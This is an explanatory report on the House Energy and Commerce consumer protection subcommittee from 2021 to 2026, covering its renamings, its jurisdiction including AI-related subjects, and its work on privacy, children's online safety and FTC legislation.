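# The House Energy and Commerce subcommittee on consumer protection, 2021 to 2026: names, jurisdiction and work on privacy and AI

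## What is this subcommittee, and why does its name keep changing?

The Committee on Energy and Commerce, a permanent committee of the US House of Representatives, splits its work among six subcommittees. One of them covers consumer protection, consumer privacy, product safety, car safety and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that polices unfair and deceptive business practices. Much of the House's work on artificial intelligence has also gone through this subcommittee.

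The subcommittee has had three names since 2021, one for each two-year Congress. Jan Schakowsky, a Democrat from Illinois, chaired it in the 117th Congress (2021-2022), when it was called the Subcommittee on Consumer Protection and Commerce. Gus Bilirakis, a Republican from Florida, took over in the 118th (2023-2024), when it became Innovation, Data, and Commerce. He has remained chair in the 119th, which began in January 2025, and the subcommittee is now called Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade.

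The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Subcommittees* page is a better guide to the subcommittee's work than the three names it has used, which could be taken for those of different bodies. The page lists interstate and foreign commerce, consumer protection and privacy, data security, motor vehicle safety, product liability, sports, and the regulation of "travel, tourism, and time". The committee traces this jurisdiction to the clause of the Constitution that lets Congress regulate commerce with foreign nations and among the states.

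### How a bill passes through the subcommittee

After a member of the House introduces a bill, the House assigns it to the committee that covers its subject, a step known as referral. House Rule X lists each committee's subjects. Those of Energy and Commerce include "consumer affairs and consumer protection" and "interstate and foreign commerce generally", as well as health, energy and communications.

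Once a bill reaches the House Energy and Commerce Committee, the *Rules of the Committee on Energy and Commerce* (2025) require a second referral, to the appropriate subcommittee, within two weeks, unless the full committee acts on the bill in that time or votes to keep it. Some bills concern more than one subcommittee. A bill on online services, for example, might fall under both this subcommittee and Communications and Technology, which covers telecommunications, internet liability and "technology generally". The chair of the full committee may then send the bill to both at once, or to one first and the other afterwards with a time limit, and so has considerable influence over who shapes it.

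The subcommittee usually begins work on a bill with a hearing. Witnesses file written testimony, summarize it aloud and answer questions from members, who alternate by party and get five minutes each. The bill's text doesn't change until a markup, a meeting at which members amend the bill and vote on whether to advance it.

After a subcommittee markup, the bill goes to the full committee, which holds its own markup and can rewrite the subcommittee's text. If the full committee approves the bill, House leaders decide whether and when the full House votes on it. If the House passes it, the Senate must pass the same text, and then the president must sign it or Congress must override a veto.

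A federal law that results from this process may also override state laws on the same subject, which lawyers call preemption. This matters a great deal for the subcommittee because many states have their own privacy laws. A member who likes the protections in a federal bill may still oppose it because of its effect on their own state's law.

The subcommittee can do little by itself. The rules allow it to hold hearings, take testimony, mark up bills and "report to the Committee", but it cannot send a bill to the House floor. Its chair needs the approval of the full committee's chair even to set the date of a hearing, and the full committee can take up a bill without waiting for the subcommittee. A subcommittee vote is therefore closer to a recommendation than to a decision, although members who have already fought over a text line by line tend to bring that text to the full committee.

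### Who chooses the name

The party that controls the House decides the subcommittee's name and jurisdiction. Under the committee's rules, its majority-party members meet on their own, as the majority caucus, to set the number, size and jurisdiction of the subcommittees before chairs are assigned. At the start of each Congress, the chair of the full committee then offers a resolution recording these decisions, including each subcommittee's name, subjects and party ratio.

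The House Energy and Commerce Committee's resolutions for the 117th, 118th and 119th Congresses each gave the chair's party more seats on this subcommittee. Frank Pallone, a Democrat from New Jersey, offered the resolution for the 117th, which gave Democrats 14 seats and Republicans 10. Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a Republican from Washington State, offered the one for the 118th, which gave Republicans 13 seats and Democrats 9. Brett Guthrie, a Republican from Kentucky, offered the one for the 119th, which gave Republicans 14 seats and Democrats 11 (House Energy and Commerce Committee, 2025). The current rules forbid a ratio less favorable to the majority than the full committee's, so a majority that shows up and votes together will also win in the subcommittee.

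House Rule X lists the subjects the full committee covers but does not name its subcommittees. The committee can rename a subcommittee by changing one line in a document it adopts every two years anyway, without a bill or a vote of the whole House. This partly explains why the name changes so often.

The name changes began before 2021. The House Energy and Commerce Democrats list the names from the 114th Congress to the 118th. Older names appear on two archived House pages, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Subcommittee on Commerce, Trade, and Consumer Protection* and *Committees*.

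| Congress | Name of the subcommittee | House majority |
|---|---|---|
| 2000s, under Cliff Stearns | Commerce, Trade, and Consumer Protection | Republican |
| 113th and 114th (2013–16) | Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade | Republican |
| 115th (2017–18) | Digital Commerce and Consumer Protection | Republican |
| 116th and 117th (2019–22) | Consumer Protection and Commerce | Democratic |
| 118th (2023–24) | Innovation, Data, and Commerce | Republican |
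| 119th (2025–26) | Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade | Republican |

Guthrie's resolution gave the subcommittee its current name, which it had also used under the Republican majorities of 2013 to 2016.

Party control only partly explains whether the subcommittee's name includes "consumer protection." Every name in the table without the phrase dates from a Republican majority, and Democrats moved the phrase to the front in 2019. But Republican majorities have used it too. Greg Walden, a Republican from Oregon, offered the resolution by which the House Energy and Commerce Committee (2017) set up the Subcommittee on Digital Commerce and Consumer Protection. Stearns, a Florida Republican, had also led a panel with the phrase in its title.

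There is also little evidence for the Democratic half of the pattern. Pallone chaired the full committee in both Democratic Congresses in the table, so they count as one choice of name, which he kept for a second term.

### The reasons given in 2023 and 2025

In late January 2023, shortly after she took over the full committee, McMorris Rodgers told Fox News that Republicans were "reorienting our subcommittees" toward the main priorities of the day, including lower energy costs and "beating China". She renamed three of the six subcommittees. Energy became Energy, Climate, and Grid Security. Environment and Climate Change became Environment, Manufacturing, and Critical Minerals. Consumer Protection and Commerce became Innovation, Data, and Commerce.

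For the last of these, Fox News reported that the more specific purpose was to find answers to the vulnerability of Americans' data to abuse by Big Tech companies and the Chinese government. This is the outlet's wording, not a quotation from McMorris Rodgers, but it accounts for the word "data". Broadband Breakfast's *New Leadership and Priorities for Republican-Led Energy and Commerce Committee* (2023) treated the new names as hints of the party's direction and reported that some responsibilities had moved between subcommittees. This subcommittee's official list of subjects changed only in punctuation, so her reasons are best read as explaining a change of emphasis.

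The first hearing under the new name closely matched the explanation. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Chairs Rodgers and Bilirakis Announce First Innovation, Data, and Commerce Subcommittee Hearing* (2023) announced a hearing on February 1, 2023, titled "Economic Danger Zone: How America Competes to Win the Future Versus China". In a joint statement, the two chairs contrasted Chinese state control of business with an American open market and promised to discuss how the United States could "beat China".

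Bilirakis opened the hearing by calling China the greatest threat to the country. In the excerpts included in the House Energy and Commerce Republicans' *Subcommittee Chair Bilirakis Opening Remarks on Competing with China*, he argued that the Chinese government had invested heavily in AI and other new technologies and had made it easy for its companies to test and deploy them, so American firms had to choose whether to move operations to China. He also said that China was trying to set the world's technical standards, and that Congress was weakening the American position by putting off national rules of its own.

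His proposals for dealing with this were less new than the name. He asked members to finish the privacy bill that the subcommittee had worked on in the previous Congress, and to lower the barriers to testing self-driving cars. He also thanked Schakowsky for their joint work on two measures that had reached the president's desk. The INFORM Consumers Act deals with stolen and counterfeit goods sold online, and his own RANSOMWARE Act requires the FTC to recommend ways to make the country more resilient to cyberattacks from abroad. These are ordinarily consumer protection matters. The new justification for them at the hearing was competition with China, which may be the clearest effect of the 2023 name.

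The documents that introduced the 2025 name give no comparable explanation for it. Guthrie's resolution uses the name without comment. His meeting notice, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Chairman Guthrie Announces House Committee on Energy and Commerce Full Committee Organizational* (2025), lists the adoption of six subcommittees as an item of business for January 15 but gives no reason for their names. The closest thing to a rationale is a general remark reported in December 2024 by Portuondo (2024) in *Republicans announce new E&C subcommittee chairs*. Guthrie said his subcommittee leaders would help advance "our America First agenda".

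WCLU Radio carried the same statement with a list of the new chairs, which already had Bilirakis as chair of Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade. If the list is as old as the statement, Republicans decided on the name some weeks before the committee met, which is the order the rules prescribe.

The change looks more like a return to old labels than a new statement about consumer policy, because Guthrie's resolution replaced all three of the 2023 names at once with names Republicans had used in the 2010s. Energy, Climate, and Grid Security became Energy. Environment, Manufacturing, and Critical Minerals became Environment, and the word "manufacturing" moved to the name of Bilirakis's subcommittee. This is an inference from the pattern, and Guthrie may have had other motives.

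### Chairs, ranking members and the 2026 election

The ranking member is the senior member of the minority party on a committee or subcommittee. At a subcommittee hearing, the chair and the ranking member each get five minutes for an opening statement, but the subcommittee chair and the full committee's chair decide together what the hearing is about and when it happens.

Schakowsky has been both chair and ranking member of the subcommittee. She was ranking member in 2017, according to the Democratic roster of the House Energy and Commerce Committee (2017). The House Energy and Commerce Democrats' *Pallone Announces Energy & Commerce Subcommittee Chairs and Democratic Roster* (2021) records her election as chair for the 117th Congress. When Republicans took the House in 2023, Bilirakis, who had been ranking member, became chair, and Schakowsky became ranking member again. The same two people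 therefore led their parties on the subcommittee for six years, through all three names.

That arrangement is about to end. Schakowsky, then 80 and in the House since 1999, announced in May 2025 that she would not run again, as Roll Call's *Progressive stalwart Rep. Jan Schakowsky announces retirement* (2025) reported. In September 2026 her office still described her as the subcommittee's ranking member (Office of Jan Schakowsky, 2026). Two months later Democrats won the House with their largest majority since 1992, according to PBS News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (2026), an Associated Press report of November 22. Bilirakis kept his seat in Florida's 12th district (Meszaros, *Pasco County election results*, 2026), but he will lose the chair because Republicans lost the majority. He could become ranking member again if Republicans choose him, though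 he would serve opposite a different Democrat.

Pallone is the likeliest person to offer the next resolution. He has been the top Democrat on the full committee since 2015 and chaired it from 2019 to 2023 (Fox, 2024, *Pallone chosen for another term as top Energy & Commerce Democrat*). In July 2026, *Pallone plots data center crackdown* (Siegel, 2026) described him as the committee's potential next chair. He said then that he wanted pollution rules, siting standards and protections for electricity customers to address the data centers that run AI, and he threatened a national halt to construction if Congress could not agree on them. Those subjects belong mostly to the energy and environment subcommittees, so they offer little guidance on what he would want from this one.

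*Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* (Keith, 2026) reported on November 23 that Democrats were preparing to take over the committee. The law firm K&L Gates, in *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026), expects the parties to settle many questions of committee membership and leadership informally before the 120th Congress convenes in January 2027. It also expects committee seats to reflect the size of the Democratic majority, which would give the next chair a larger margin than Bilirakis's 14 to 11.

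In early December 2026, the subcommittee's next chair and name were still undecided. Returning to the name Consumer Protection and Commerce would fit Pallone's record, but he is not required to reuse it.

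## Did the subcommittee's jurisdiction change along with its name?

The subcommittee's official list of subjects has stayed the same since 2021, through two changes of name. The House Energy and Commerce Committee wrote the current list for the 117th Congress, when Democrats held the majority and the subcommittee was called Consumer Protection and Commerce. Republicans kept the wording in 2023 and 2025, removing only a stray comma after "consumer protection". The party ratio changed, which affects the outcome of subcommittee votes but not which bills the subcommittee receives.

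The last real change to the subcommittee's jurisdiction list came in 2021, when its name stayed the same. The table compares the jurisdiction texts from the 115th Congress to the 119th, with the three matching ones in one column.

| Subject | 115th (2017–18) | 116th (2019–20) | 117th, 118th and 119th (2021–26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce | "Interstate and foreign commerce", including trade | Same | Same |
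| Commercial practices | Includes sports, with the FTC in parentheses | Same | Includes sports; the FTC has its own entry |
| Privacy | "privacy matters generally" | "privacy matters" | "consumer privacy" |
| Data security | Present | Present | Present, paired with consumer privacy |
| Cybersecurity | Absent | Absent | Present |
| Product safety agency | Consumer Product Safety Commission | "Consumer Protection Safety Commission" | "Consumer Protection Safety Commission" |
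| Product liability; motor vehicle safety; travel, tourism and time | Present | Present | Present |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | Absent | Absent | Present |
| National Semiconductor Technology Center | Absent | Absent | Present |
| Department of Commerce and Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Absent | Absent | Present, where they relate to the subjects above |
| Party ratio, majority first | Not given | 14–10 | 14–10, then 13–9, then 14–11 |

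One row of the table contains a mistake in an agency's name. In 2017, the House Energy and Commerce Committee correctly named the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which regulates the safety of household products. The committee's *116th Congress Subcommittee Jurisdictions and Ratios* uses "Consumer Protection Safety Commission" instead, and the error has been in every version since, under both parties. The entry for the Health subcommittee also has "Control Substances Act" instead of "Controlled Substances Act" in 2021, 2023 and 2025.

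Errors like these suggest that each new majority started from the previous document and changed only what it wanted to. In 2023, the House Energy and Commerce Committee removed "environmental justice" from the entries for the energy, environment and health subcommittees. In 2025, it added "streaming, media" and "all aspects of the Communications Act of 1934" to the entry for Communications and Technology. Republicans were therefore willing to edit the entries in both years, but they did not change this subcommittee's.

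The other 2023 names also had little to do with the subcommittees' listed jurisdictions. "Climate" and "critical minerals" were added to the names of the energy and environment subcommittees, but neither term appeared in the subjects listed for them.

### The 2021 rewrite

Some of the 2021 additions were larger than others. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration sets and enforces safety standards for cars, and motor vehicle safety was already on the list, so naming the agency probably just made an existing power explicit. The same may be true of the FTC, which before 2021 appeared only in parentheses after "regulation of commercial practices". Once the FTC had its own entry, a bill about its budget or staff would clearly belong to the subcommittee, even if the bill didn't concern a particular commercial practice.

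The House Energy and Commerce Committee listed cybersecurity among the subcommittee's subjects when Cliff Stearns chaired it in the 2000s, but only as one of the "homeland security-related aspects" of its other work. The committee's Republicans had the same wording on their website in 2009. Cybersecurity was gone from the list by 2017 and returned in 2021 without the link to homeland security.

The National Semiconductor Technology Center, a research body for computer chips, looks like the clearest new subject, since chips don't appear in any of the earlier texts. The closing phrase about the Department of Commerce and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau covers those two bodies only where their work touches something already on the list, such as consumer privacy.

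The change in privacy jurisdiction matters most for the later history. In 2017 and 2019, both this subcommittee and Communications and Technology had general jurisdiction over privacy, listed as "privacy matters" for the former and "cybersecurity, privacy, and data security" for the latter. The 2021 text divided the subject, giving this subcommittee "consumer privacy and data security" and Communications and Technology "communications privacy and data security".

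On a plain reading, a bill about stores or data brokers that sell customers' personal details would go to this subcommittee, while a bill about a phone company's call records would go to Communications and Technology. A bill about medical records may go to neither, because the Health subcommittee has jurisdiction over the privacy of health information technology. The division between this subcommittee and Communications and Technology is unclear for messaging apps, which are both consumer products and a means of communication, and for cybersecurity, which both list with no qualifier.

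### Did data policy move in 2023?

The entries for this subcommittee and for Communications and Technology are the same in the 2021 and 2023 resolutions, apart from a comma in this subcommittee's entry. The resolutions therefore do not support the claim, made in some online accounts, that data policy moved to this subcommittee from Communications and Technology in the 118th Congress, when "data" entered its name. If the written boundary on privacy moved at all, it moved two years earlier, under Democrats.

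Reporting from January 2023 supports this. Fox News' *House Republicans announce major shakeup* listed Communications and Technology among the subcommittees that would "remain unchanged". Dillon (2023), in *E&C Republicans elevate climate in subcommittee shakeup*, reported that Republicans meant the new names to highlight the policy areas they would focus on for the next two years.

The subcommittee's work on data also began long before 2023. "Privacy matters generally" was on its list under Stearns. In 2013, Lee Terry of Nebraska chaired the panel, which was also called Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade at the time. That year, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade* page credited it with leading the full committee's work on "individual privacy in the online ecosystem".

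The mistaken account may come from a loose reading of the news. Broadband Breakfast reported that responsibilities had shifted but did not specify which ones. Fox News gave the example of climate change, which was to go to the energy subcommittee. A reader who saw "data" in one of the new names could easily have assumed that data policy had moved too.

In November 2026, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's website still used the older wording: "privacy matters generally" for this subcommittee and just "privacy" for Communications and Technology. The page also left out the 2021 additions to this subcommittee's jurisdiction, so anyone comparing it with the 2025 resolution would find differences that look recent but are several years old.

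The subcommittee's work could still have changed in practice. The full committee's chair chooses where to send a bill that concerns more than one subcommittee, and the committee's rules also allow a temporary subcommittee of members from the panels concerned, if the full committee approves. McMorris Rodgers could therefore have sent more data bills to Bilirakis without changing the resolution. Showing that she did would require comparing the referrals of data bills in the 117th and 118th Congresses. The next chair could also easily reverse such a shift.

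### Where artificial intelligence fits

The words "artificial intelligence" do not appear in any of the five texts, for this subcommittee or any other. "Innovation" and "manufacturing" appear only in subcommittee names. Axios' *Key House tech panels take shape* (2025) reported that another House committee, Financial Services, had renamed one of its panels the subcommittee on Digital Assets, Financial Technology, and Artificial Intelligence.

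Even without naming AI, the list can still cover it, because most of the entries are activities and agencies, and a listed activity still counts when a company uses AI to do it. A firm that lies about what its chatbot can do is engaging in a commercial practice that the FTC polices. A bill on chatbots that harm children would fit under consumer protection, and one on the personal information used to train a model would fit under consumer privacy.

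Self-driving cars fall under the subcommittee's jurisdiction over motor vehicle safety. Rule X of the *Rules of the House of Representatives* supports this, since it gives transportation safety to the Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure but excludes automobile safety.

The subcommittee has also acted on its claim to jurisdiction over computer chips, which AI systems need in large numbers. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Chairmen Guthrie and Bilirakis Announce Hearing on the Semiconductor Ecosystem* announced a hearing on computing power and competition. In 2026, the committee reported that the subcommittee had approved the Memory Chip Competitiveness Assessment Act by voice vote at a markup of twelve bills.

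Communications and Technology has the broadest phrase of all, "technology generally", which has been on its list since at least 2017. Read literally, this could cover every AI bill that comes to the full committee. The chair's power to choose between the two subcommittees is therefore especially important for AI bills, which both can often reasonably claim.

Communications and Technology has a stronger claim to one issue, the liability of internet services. US law largely protects websites from lawsuits over what their users post, and that subcommittee's jurisdiction has included this protection by name since 2021. A bill on whether the protection also covers text written by a chatbot would most naturally go there. The 2025 addition of the Communications Act of 1934 to its jurisdiction strengthens the claim, because the protection is a section of that act.

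Many AI questions go to other committees instead of Energy and Commerce. A jurisdiction resolution can only divide up the subjects that Rule X gives the full committee. Rule X gives scientific research, the National Science Foundation and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. This subcommittee's list mentions the Department of Commerce, which includes NIST, but Rule X takes precedence.

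This matters because NIST houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests AI models and works on standards for them. In June 2026 the Science Committee marked up a bill on the center, H.R. 9363. According to the committee's Republicans, members added provisions on standards for AI agents and on research into explaining how AI models work. The predecessor of Energy and Commerce had jurisdiction over NIST, then called the Bureau of Standards, until the House moved that jurisdiction to a new science committee in 1958, according to the notes to Rule X.

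The Judiciary Committee has another large share of the jurisdiction. Rule X gives it criminal law, civil liberties, copyright, patents and "unlawful restraints and monopolies". It would handle a dispute over whether AI companies may train models on copyrighted books, as well as a bill to change antitrust law for the AI industry. This subcommittee's claim to the FTC is therefore limited, because the agency enforces both consumer protection and antitrust law, and Judiciary has jurisdiction over the antitrust laws in the House.

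### How one bill reached the subcommittee

A short bill shows how these divisions work in practice. Gabe Evans, a Republican from Colorado, introduced H.R. 6259 with Debbie Dingell, a Democrat from Michigan, on November 21, 2025. The U.S. House of Representatives' *No Fentanyl on Social Media Act* (2025) would require the FTC to report to Congress within a year on how minors get fentanyl through social media. The report would cover how dealers use the platforms, how the platforms' design affects access to the drug, and how well the companies' countermeasures work. The FTC would prepare it with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA).

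The House sent the bill to Energy and Commerce "and in addition" to Judiciary, and each committee was to consider only the provisions within its jurisdiction. The bill doesn't explain the second referral. Likely reasons are that the DEA is part of the Department of Justice and that the bill would let the FTC, in consultation with the attorney general, withhold details that could compromise police tactics. Rule X gives Judiciary jurisdiction over "criminal law enforcement", and the notes to the rule add bills relating to the Department of Justice.

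Three Energy and Commerce subcommittees had some connection to the bill. The consumer protection subcommittee had the strongest, because the bill's main instruction is to the FTC and the subcommittee's list includes "the Federal Trade Commission". Its entry for "consumer affairs and consumer protection" is a second basis. The Health subcommittee's list includes the FDA and drug misuse, but the bill would not change drug law. Communications and Technology could have claimed this social media bill under "technology generally", but the bill would not change the liability of internet services.

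The bill went to this subcommittee on the day Evans introduced it. According to LegiPlex, a service that tracks legislation, the subcommittee marked up the bill on December 11 and then forwarded it to the full committee by voice vote. The subcommittee's name does not suggest a report on fentanyl and teenagers, but the entry on its jurisdiction list that fits best had been there in some form since at least the 2000s.

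By contrast, the U.S. Senate's version of the same proposal, the *No Fentanyl on Social Media Act* (2026), went only to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Jon Husted, a Republican from Ohio, introduced it in January with three other senators.

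## What has it done on privacy and the Federal Trade Commission?

The subcommittee has taken up a comprehensive consumer privacy bill in every Congress since 2021, and none has become law. The United States has federal privacy laws for particular kinds of data, such as medical records, but no general one. The 2022 bill got the furthest, passing the full committee 53 to 2. The 2024 bill passed the subcommittee but never came to a vote in the full committee. The 2026 bill has had a subcommittee hearing.

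### Recovering consumers' money, 2021

On April 22, 2021, the Supreme Court took away one of the FTC's main ways of recovering money for fraud victims. The case, *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, concerned a payday lending business that a lower court had ordered to pay about $1.3 billion. For decades the FTC had gone straight to federal court under section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets a judge issue a "permanent injunction", and judges had ordered refunds along with the injunctions. The justices held unanimously that the section allows only orders to stop unlawful conduct. The FTC could still seek refunds in court, but usually only after winning an administrative case, which is slower.

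Five days later, the subcommittee held a hearing on the Consumer Protection and Recovery Act, a bill by Tony Cárdenas, a California Democrat, that would have amended section 13(b) to let the FTC seek refunds. Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, then the FTC's acting chair, testified in favor of restoring that power. Republicans said they also wanted refunds for fraud victims but objected that the bill did too little to protect honest companies. The House passed the bill 221 to 205 in July 2021, but the Senate never took it up.

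The FTC still recovered some money after the ruling. According to a letter by Raskin and Pallone (2025), the amount it returned to the public or sent to the Treasury was $639.8 million in fiscal year 2022 and $616.8 million in 2023.

### The 2022 privacy bill

The American Data Privacy and Protection Act began as a draft that Pallone, McMorris Rodgers and Roger Wicker, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, released on June 2, 2022. Hunton's *House Subcommittee Passes Comprehensive Federal Privacy Legislation* calls it the "Three Corners" draft, because three of the four leaders of the two committees supported it. The fourth was Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who chaired the Senate committee. Schakowsky and Bilirakis joined Pallone and McMorris Rodgers as sponsors of the House version.

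The bill's central rule, data minimization, would let a company collect and use personal data only as far as necessary to provide what the customer had asked for, or for one of a list of permitted purposes such as preventing fraud. People would gain rights to see, correct, delete and export their data, and to refuse targeted advertising. The bill would ban targeted advertising to anyone under 17, and would ban using personal data in ways that discriminate by race, sex or other protected traits. Large companies whose algorithms could cause serious harm would have to assess those algorithms every year and send the results to the FTC.

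The FTC, state attorneys general and California's privacy agency would enforce these rules. Individuals could also sue, starting two years after the law took effect, but they would first have to give the FTC and their state's attorney general the chance to take over the case. In exchange, the bill would override most state privacy laws, with exceptions that included state laws on civil rights and data breaches and the Illinois law on fingerprints and face scans.

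The subcommittee's formal work on the bill was brief. Plural Policy's *American Data Privacy and Protection Act* (2022) shows that it received the bill on June 22 and forwarded it by voice vote the next day, although it had already held a hearing on the draft. The full committee did more of the detailed work. On July 20, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Full Committee Markup Action Sheet* (2022), it adopted a complete replacement text from Pallone and six amendments to that text, all by voice vote. It voted 48 to 8 to reject an amendment from Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, that would have let states keep or pass stronger laws.

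Hendrix (2022), in *American Data Privacy and Protection Act Clears Committee*, reported that only Eshoo and Nanette Díaz Barragán, another California Democrat, voted against the bill itself. No comprehensive privacy bill had come this close to a vote in either chamber, according to *American Data Privacy and Protection Act heads for US House floor*, from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. Schakowsky told reporters that she hoped for a floor vote the following week, and Bloomberg Government's *Landmark Tech Privacy Protection Bill Approved by House Panel* reported that she had been talking to House leaders about it.

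The full House never voted on the bill. California's governor and its privacy agency objected that it would replace a stronger state law, parts of which the state's voters had approved in 2020. On September 1, Nancy Pelosi, who represented San Francisco and as Speaker controlled the House schedule, praised the committee's work but said that the bill did not guarantee Californians the same protections. Cantwell, who considered the enforcement provisions too weak, also opposed the bill. National Law Review's *Moving Closer to Federal Data Privacy Act* had noted her opposition before the full committee voted. If the House had passed the bill, it would have gone next to Cantwell's committee.

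The full committee filed its report on December 30, 2022, and the bill went onto the calendar of measures ready for the House floor, according to LegiScan's *American Data Privacy and Protection Act* (2022). The bill died when the 117th Congress ended four days later.

### The 2024 privacy bill

McMorris Rodgers, by then chair of the full committee, negotiated the next bill with Cantwell, and they released a draft of the American Privacy Rights Act in April 2024. It kept the 2022 bill's general design, with data minimization, individual rights, a national standard and private lawsuits, but tightened enforcement in ways that answered some of Cantwell's earlier objections. People could sue as soon as the law took effect, without the 2022 bill's two-year wait, and companies could not force customers into private arbitration over serious privacy harms. The draft also let people opt out of having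 an algorithm make important decisions about them, such as those about jobs or housing, and it exempted many small businesses.

The subcommittee held a hearing on the draft on April 17 and forwarded a revised version by voice vote on May 23. Members of both parties said it still needed work. The revised version added stronger privacy rules for children and teenagers, which Pallone had asked for.

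The agreement broke down in June, when McMorris Rodgers circulated a new text without the civil rights protections and the algorithm provisions. She made the cuts to win over Republicans, but civil rights and consumer groups withdrew their support and Democrats objected. House Republican leaders still opposed the bill, partly because it allowed private lawsuits. On June 27, McMorris Rodgers canceled the full committee's markup minutes before it was to start. Pallone blamed Republican leaders for interfering with the committee. McMorris Rodgers had already announced her retirement from Congress, and the bill did not advance.

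### The 2026 privacy bill

Guthrie started again in February 2025 with an all-Republican privacy working group led by John Joyce of Pennsylvania. The group received more than 250 written responses and met more than 170 organizations, according to Workforce Bulletin's *One Nation, One Privacy Law*. Joyce chaired a different subcommittee, Oversight and Investigations, so the drafting took place largely outside Bilirakis's panel.

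Joyce introduced the resulting bill, the SECURE Data Act (H.R. 8413), on April 21, 2026, and it was also referred to the Judiciary Committee (U.S. Congress, *Securing and Establishing Consumer Uniform Rights and Enforcement over Data Act*, 2026). The bill would give people the right to see, correct, delete and transfer their personal data, and to opt out of its sale and of targeted advertising, according to Mayer Brown's *House Republicans Introduce Secure Data Act* (2026). Companies would need consent before processing sensitive data.

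The 2026 bill also has a data minimization rule, but it is looser than the 2022 bill's. Companies could collect what is "adequate, relevant, and reasonably necessary" for the purposes they have disclosed. Under the 2022 bill, a flashlight app that wanted to record which other apps a person used would have had to connect this to its service or to a permitted purpose. Under the 2026 bill, it might only need to disclose a purpose that the records would serve. Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, criticized this standard at the subcommittee's June 3 hearing, saying that few consumers read privacy policies and none can change them.

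Members mostly split along party lines at that hearing, which Roll Call described in *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026). Guthrie presented the bill as an alternative to European regulation, and Bilirakis said it would give businesses certainty. But two Republicans had doubts about consent. Kat Cammack of Florida wanted companies to get a clear opt-in before sharing people's data, and Cliff Bentz of Oregon said he often clicks "yes" without reading the terms.

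| | 2022 bill | 2024 bill | 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Both parties | Both parties | Republicans |
| Subcommittee | Voice vote, June 23, 2022 | Voice vote, May 23, 2024 | Hearing, June 3, 2026 |
| Full committee | 53–2, July 20, 2022 | Chair canceled markup | No vote by end of August 2026 |
| Limit on collection | What the service or a permitted purpose needs | Similar to 2022 | What the company's disclosed purposes need |
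| State privacy laws | Displaces most, with listed exceptions | Displaces most, with listed exceptions | Displaces all related to its provisions |
| Private lawsuits | Yes, after two years | Yes, from the start | No |
| Algorithm assessments | Yes | Yes, until the June text | No |

In late August 2026, LegiScan's *SECURE Data Act* (2026) still listed referral as the bill's last action. When the draft came out, Cameron Kerry of the Brookings Institution argued in *Springtime in Washington means it's time for another round* (2026) that it departed from the earlier bipartisan bills and deepened the disagreements that a compromise would have to settle. The bill will expire when the 119th Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

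### Children's online safety and other consumer bills

The subcommittee had more success with children's safety. On December 11, 2025, the day it marked up the fentanyl bill, it also sent the full committee a package of other bills on children's internet use. Sammy's Law, which would let parents connect outside safety software to a child's social media accounts, passed by voice vote. The App Store Accountability Act, which would make app stores check users' ages and get parents' consent, also passed by voice vote. An update of the federal children's privacy law passed 14 to 10, according to Congress Docket's *Full Committee Markup of Nine Bills* (2026).

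The full committee reshaped the package in March 2026, combining twelve bills into the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act, which it approved by 28 to 24, according to its *Full Committee Markup Recap*. It separately approved Sammy's Law by 36 to 16 and the app store bill by 26 to 23. The children's privacy update was not among the eight bills that the full committee reported that day.

Guthrie and Pallone then negotiated a compromise, which they announced in June. It added privacy protections for minors and a federal registry of data brokers, companies that trade in personal information. It also let states enforce stricter laws of their own. On June 29 the House passed the revised bill by 267 to 117, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). House leaders had used a fast procedure that requires two-thirds of the votes cast, and the bill got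 eleven more than it needed.

The main obstacle is now the Senate. The House bill requires platforms to have "reasonable policies" against certain harms, such as sexual exploitation and drug sales. The Senate's Kids Online Safety Act would impose a "duty of care", a legal obligation to prevent harms that include eating disorders and depression. Supporters of the Senate bill believe the House standard would be too easy to meet, while critics of a duty of care fear platforms would suppress lawful speech to avoid liability. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, called the House compromise "dead in the Senate", according to MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Unveil Revised Kids Safety Bill* (2026).

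Hagen (2026) reported in *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* that the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved its own bill on August 5. In October, Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026) reported that lawmakers had still not agreed on a common version. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, hoped to add a minimum age for social media to any compromise after the election.

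The subcommittee also continued its more traditional consumer protection work. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Chairmen Guthrie and Bilirakis Announce Hearing on Legislation* listed twelve bills for a hearing on July 22, 2026, on subjects including recycling claims on packaging, nitrous oxide, debt settlement and software that buys up event tickets. Five of the bills had sponsors from both parties, and one was Pallone's own. The App Store Freedom Act, from Cammack and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, was probably the most far-reaching for the technology industry. It would loosen Apple's and Google's control over how people install and pay for apps.

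### The removal of the FTC's Democratic commissioners

Many of these bills rely on the FTC to enforce them. On March 18, 2025, President Trump fired the agency's two Democratic commissioners, Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. This left two Republicans on a five-member commission, according to Roll Call's *Trump fires Democratic FTC commissioners Slaughter, Bedoya* (2025). By law, a president could remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Trump cited none of these reasons, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) notes.

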